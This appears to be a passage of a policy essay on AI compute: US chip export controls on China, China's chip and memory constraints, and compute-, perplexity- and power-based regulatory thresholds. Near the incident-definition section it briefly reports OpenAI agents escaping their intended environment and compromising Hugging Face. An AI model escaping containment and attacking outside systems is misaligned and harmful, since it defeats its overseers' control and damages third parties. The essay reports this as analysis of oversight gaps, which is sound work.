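In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need an export license because of its memory bandwidth and interconnect. The restriction lasted three months. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration then assured Nvidia that it could resume sales.

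President Trump went further on December 8, 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for such chips. They must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The MI325X falls just within these limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

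The January rule was a better measure of chips than earlier rules because it covered both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. It was also far more permissive. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more bandwidth, so it beats the H20 at training and inference. The level of the threshold mattered more to Chinese buyers than the choice of metric.

Few of the AI chips that the US has approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS licensed that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the approvals. Nvidia stopped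 these shipments in November. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that interim chief executive Colette Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's new chair said only that "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

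Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing time in data centers abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes May 31 guidance from BIS confirming that the license requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. Chinese companies could still rent from data centers owned by others.

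The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip limits that the government never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to get advanced processors made abroad.

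Nobody can judge the November rule by its results yet. It controls who uses a chip rather than what the chip can do, so Nvidia cannot get around it by slowing one part of a chip. BIS has lost some of the simplicity it valued in 2022, because data center operators now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

### Chips or electricity

Chinese and foreign commentators often name electricity as China's advantage in AI. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's power construction could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times, calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave", an allusion to a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. The minimum formula expresses the same idea. The commentators are right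 that power is plentiful in China, but something else may be limiting its AI.

China's results so far suggest that it is short of the input that limits AI computing. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% went to the United States, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap in data center capacity is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. The US therefore has 2.3 times as much data center capacity but seven times as much AI computing, or about three times as much computing per gigawatt. The comparison is rough, because the capacity figures include data centers that do no AI work.

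Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but it has far less computing capacity than the largest US one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to identify and count the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Using Huawei's chip sales, they then estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Their range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents puts Horinger between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2.

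Electricity does not explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the working buildings at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is about twice what OpenAI needed per H100-equivalent for the capacity it added in 2025. At that rate, matching Colossus 2 with Huawei's chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts. China added about 370 gigawatts of renewable generating capacity in 2024 alone, although solar and wind farms run well below their maximum output on average.

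The chips would be much harder to find. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and in a September 2026 study Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for the year at 880,000. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would have to send every chip it made for about 15 months to a single site. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the racks at Horinger are empty, in line with reported occupancy in the area. Empty racks in a powered building would suggest a chip shortage, although they might also mean too few customers. Everlyn and colleagues dismiss the general idea that China's data centers are empty as a "lazy" assumption.

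A larger site would be a partial exception. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese AI company Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would power the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Either the site uses chips from several Chinese makers or much of it still has no chips.

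Buyers' behavior also points to chips as the limit. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds what it can make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Buyers also pay smugglers for chips, which they would not do if electricity were the scarce input. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trade records give it some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

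### Logic or memory

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that a shortage of memory, not processors, is limiting Huawei's chip output in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, across three models. The 950DT appears twice in the table because its memory comes from two sources.

| Ascend chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, not HBM |
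| 910C | 430,000 | Old stocks of Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM made in China |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the Huawei chips have no HBM. The 950PR reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C, and Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage of inference that depends least on bandwidth. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which reads at 4 terabytes a second. If processors were scarcer than HBM, Huawei would have no reason to put them into chips with slow memory. The December 2024 rule was slow to have an effect because Huawei had stockpiled a large amount of HBM before it came into force. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

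China is also short of advanced processors. The 2022 rule restricted tools for Chinese factories that make processors of 16 nanometers and below, and ASML has never been able to sell its EUV tools there. The best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Huawei cut the area of each processor piece from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's processors from TSMC, through stocks it built up despite the controls.

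The restrictions on chipmaking tools have held far better than the chip thresholds. Nvidia could get under a threshold within weeks, but Epoch AI thinks China will not have an EUV industry until after 2030.

Epoch AI expects growth in China's own HBM production to cut Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two leads gives about 100 in 2028, so Huawei would make around 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. Adding smuggled HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply would raise that to only 11%. By then, slow processors would hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory. The calculation assumes that output rises in step with the HBM supply, so it cannot prove that HBM is the limit, but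 the 750,000 chips with slower memory are evidence that it is.

Imports could add to China's computing power much faster than domestic production. If all 879,000 licensed chips had been H200s, they would have equaled Huawei's entire 2026 output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

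Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented, and predicted that developers would prefer Western chips whenever they could get them. Huawei's chips are therefore less useful to customers than their specifications suggest.

### When electricity could matter

China can already make up for some of these weaknesses by using more electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system, while an Nvidia rack has 72 chips. Each Ascend is only a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that with five times as many chips, the whole system does almost twice as much arithmetic as the rack. It also draws about four times as much power, which matters less where electricity is cheap. Power can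 make up for inefficient chips, but Huawei still needs five times as many of them, each with its own HBM.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains the best version of the opposing view. One participant expects China to stay well behind until at least 2027 but gives it a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then China might have mastered EUV and American companies might face power shortages that Chinese companies would not.

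As a rough test, suppose that power limits the United States to 17 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2030, its 72% share of the IEA-based average of 24 gigawatts a year. At the efficiency the current trend implies for 2030, that capacity would run about 93 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei's output grows 2.5-fold a year from 2026, as fast as the world's has grown since 2024, Huawei would make the equivalent of 34 million H100s in 2030, a little over a third of the American additions. Both assumptions favor China, because American companies are already on course to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026 and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to grow far more slowly.

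At Horinger's efficiency, 34 million H100-equivalents would draw about 70 gigawatts. Few countries other than China could build that much supply for a single industry in a year. If China had that many chips, its power stations would determine how many it could run. Until it can make chips in those numbers, building more power stations will not give it more AI computing.

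## Rules that count operations, chips or megawatts

The US export thresholds are one example of governments regulating AI through the computing it needs. Officials can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, but they can count the operations used to train it, the chips a company buys or the electricity a site draws. Whoever picks one of these numbers has to assume something about what limits AI. A rule about training operations, for example, works only as long as developers need more operations to build a more capable model.

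### Training operations

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both exceed this threshold, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers risky.

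California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

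| Law | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed in July 2026, not yet in force |

California requires developers above the threshold to publish a transparency report and to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. New York has opened registration for large developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline as January 1. Illinois goes furthest and will require large developers to have an outside audit every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California lawmakers had dropped a similar requirement in response to objections,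 according to a California State Assembly analysis.

In early 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws are largely based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to better models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text. Caputo cited growing evidence that it was reaching its limits, and noted that companies were turning to reasoning, in which a finished model does more computation for each answer. Pretraining has since improved faster than before. But the thresholds have still become weaker, because developers now need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability.

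Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as mentioned earlier, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many took far less, according to a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out. California also counts reinforcement learning, so most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under its law.

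Anthropic itself is probably still covered. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that McCandlish's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But most of Anthropic's releases would not be subject to the per-model duties, such as California's transparency report.

Lowering the line to keep up with better algorithms would bring those models back under the rules, but it would also begin to cover the small developers that lawmakers meant to spare. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 43,000 H100s for three months. At $1.40 to $2.40 per chip-hour, that costs $130 million to $220 million, which few universities or start-ups could pay. Suppose that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years,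 a model of the same ability takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $14 million to $25 million. Leaving the line where it is would exempt increasingly capable models.

Supporters of thresholds can answer that nothing else is as easy to check in advance. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, but can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls training compute an increasingly unreliable proxy for ability but finds that it still has advantages many alternatives lack. The paper suggests reviewing the thresholds periodically and combining them with other evaluations. These are good reasons to use a threshold to decide which models to examine, but poor reasons to use one to decide which models are safe.

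California has begun such a review. The California Department of Technology invites comments on the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer on its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In November the state also released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

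The definition of an incident matters as well as the definition of a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

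### Measuring how well a model predicts text

A limit on what training achieves, rather than what goes into it, would not go out of date each time algorithms improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit on November 22, 2026, with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

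On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity falls with any gain from pretraining, whether it comes from more chips, better data or better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures Pachocki published for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and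 14% a year in the second. A regulator counting operations would have noticed the change only if OpenAI's training runs had grown at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it does not capture what models learn through reinforcement learning, including much of what they know about coding and solving science problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement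 learning instead.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of the limit in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during that time without using them, so progress could catch up very quickly if the limit lapsed or someone stole the algorithms. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. They still favor the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could start with this limit and add others.

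A regulator who relied on either operation counts or perplexity alone would miss some models. A small run with excellent algorithms can lower perplexity while staying under 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that owes its abilities to a huge amount of reinforcement learning can exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and still have ordinary perplexity. A regulator who required both numbers would mainly miss models whose reinforcement learning was effective but used little compute.

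Comparing companies would take more work, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code and a different sample of code would give different numbers. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared sample. The figures could also show progress before models are released. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, and the one from November scored well above the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心.

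Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company's progress can therefore depend on its total stock of chips even when none of its training runs is very large.

### Chips and the firms that make them

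Governments can control that stock by regulating the few companies that supply it. This works if chips stay scarce and only a few companies make them. In 2026, EUV tools, HBM and the leading AI chips were all still scarce and made by few companies. The controls have also had an effect, since half of the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 have no HBM.

The input that currently limits computing may be a poor one to control. Packaging was the main shortage in 2024, but TSMC multiplied its capacity within a few years and customers found other suppliers, so a government that had relied on controlling packaging would have lost much of its leverage. EUV tools were not the binding limit in 2026, but only ASML makes them, and Epoch AI expects China to lack an EUV industry until after 2030. HBM falls between the two because its makers are few and slow to expand, but Chinese production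 is growing.

Restricting an input that is not the limiting one also does not reduce output until the restriction is severe enough to make it the limit. In the invented example from the start, HBM allows 8 million accelerators and packaging allows 9 million. Cutting the packaging supply by 10% leaves enough for 8.1 million, so output stays at 8 million. A 20% cut lowers output to 7.2 million.

Controls on tools also take effect slowly. Chipmakers already own 250 to 300 EUV tools, which a ban on new ones does not affect. A government also cannot recall the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 0.2% of that number, so controls on new chips cannot keep training runs below the American thresholds.

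Supply controls can do much more about the total. If the world's stock keeps tripling each year, chips sold before 2026 will make up only about a ninth of it by the end of 2027. Supporters of these controls can also point out that the same chips are used for training, experiments and inference, so the controls still work when companies shift from one use to another.

A proposed second version of New York's law, the RAISE Act 2.0, could limit the total computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). On Kaplan's account of research, such a cap would slow the search for better algorithms, which a threshold for a single run would not affect. The cap would also limit how many users a company could serve, so it would cost companies more than a single-run threshold would.

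### The size of a site

Power use is hard to hide, so it appeals to anyone who wants to check an agreement from outside. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing at Huawei's Horinger site from satellite pictures of its cooling units. The reasoning is that a large training run needs one large site, so watching the large sites will reveal the large runs.

Companies have mostly preferred single sites of several gigawatts to linked ones. But such sites are far larger than a run at the legal thresholds requires. At 1.7 kilowatts per H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP draws about 73 megawatts, less than half the power of Horinger. Many data centers of that size do no AI work, so power is a weak sign of such a run. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would draw about 6 gigawatts, and power would be a far better sign of a run that large.

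Training can also be spread over several sites, although even Epoch AI's design for this used sites of 300 to 800 megawatts, all bigger than Horinger. A more basic weakness is that a power reading shows how much a site could compute, not what it is computing. AI companies split their capacity about equally among training, experiments and inference, so a gigawatt site may be serving chatbot users. Outside estimates are also rough, and the top of the range for Horinger was about four times the bottom.

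Better algorithms weaken this kind of monitoring just as they weaken thresholds. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal which argued that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be enough. Nesov's point about Anthropic's strongest models makes this problem less urgent but does not remove it. If the operations needed fell by two-thirds each year, the 73 megawatts would fall to about 8 in two years, even with the same chips.

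Supporters of monitoring can reply that advanced AI needs more than one training run. Companies also need computing for research and for serving users, and only large sites can provide it in bulk. Inspections could help establish what a site is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems to verify such figures.

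### Counting inference and memory

A rule that also counted inference would cover companies whose influence comes from running models. If two companies each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one runs it on a thousand chips and the other on a million, the second can put a thousand times as much computation into reasoning or research agents. The American thresholds treat the two companies alike.

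Inference is harder to count than training, which takes a fixed number of operations. Inference goes on for as long as anyone uses the model, and the amount changes from day to day. Regulators would probably have to count the capacity a company has available, and FLOP/s is a poor measure of that because it leaves out memory. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index includes memory, but it is more complicated than a figure from a chip's specifications, and developers could dispute the weight it gives each part.

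Counting HBM would be simpler, since three companies make nearly all of it and know who buys it. But the count would leave out the half of Huawei's 2026 output that uses ordinary memory, and chips that hold their memory on the processor. It would work better as a check on the number of accelerators that companies report than as a measure of AI capacity.

Any threshold for inference would also need frequent revision. A company whose agent capacity grew as fast as the world's, 4.6-fold a year, would pass a threshold of ten times its present capacity in about 18 months. If capacity were measured in FLOP/s, which grows more slowly, the company would take about 29 months.
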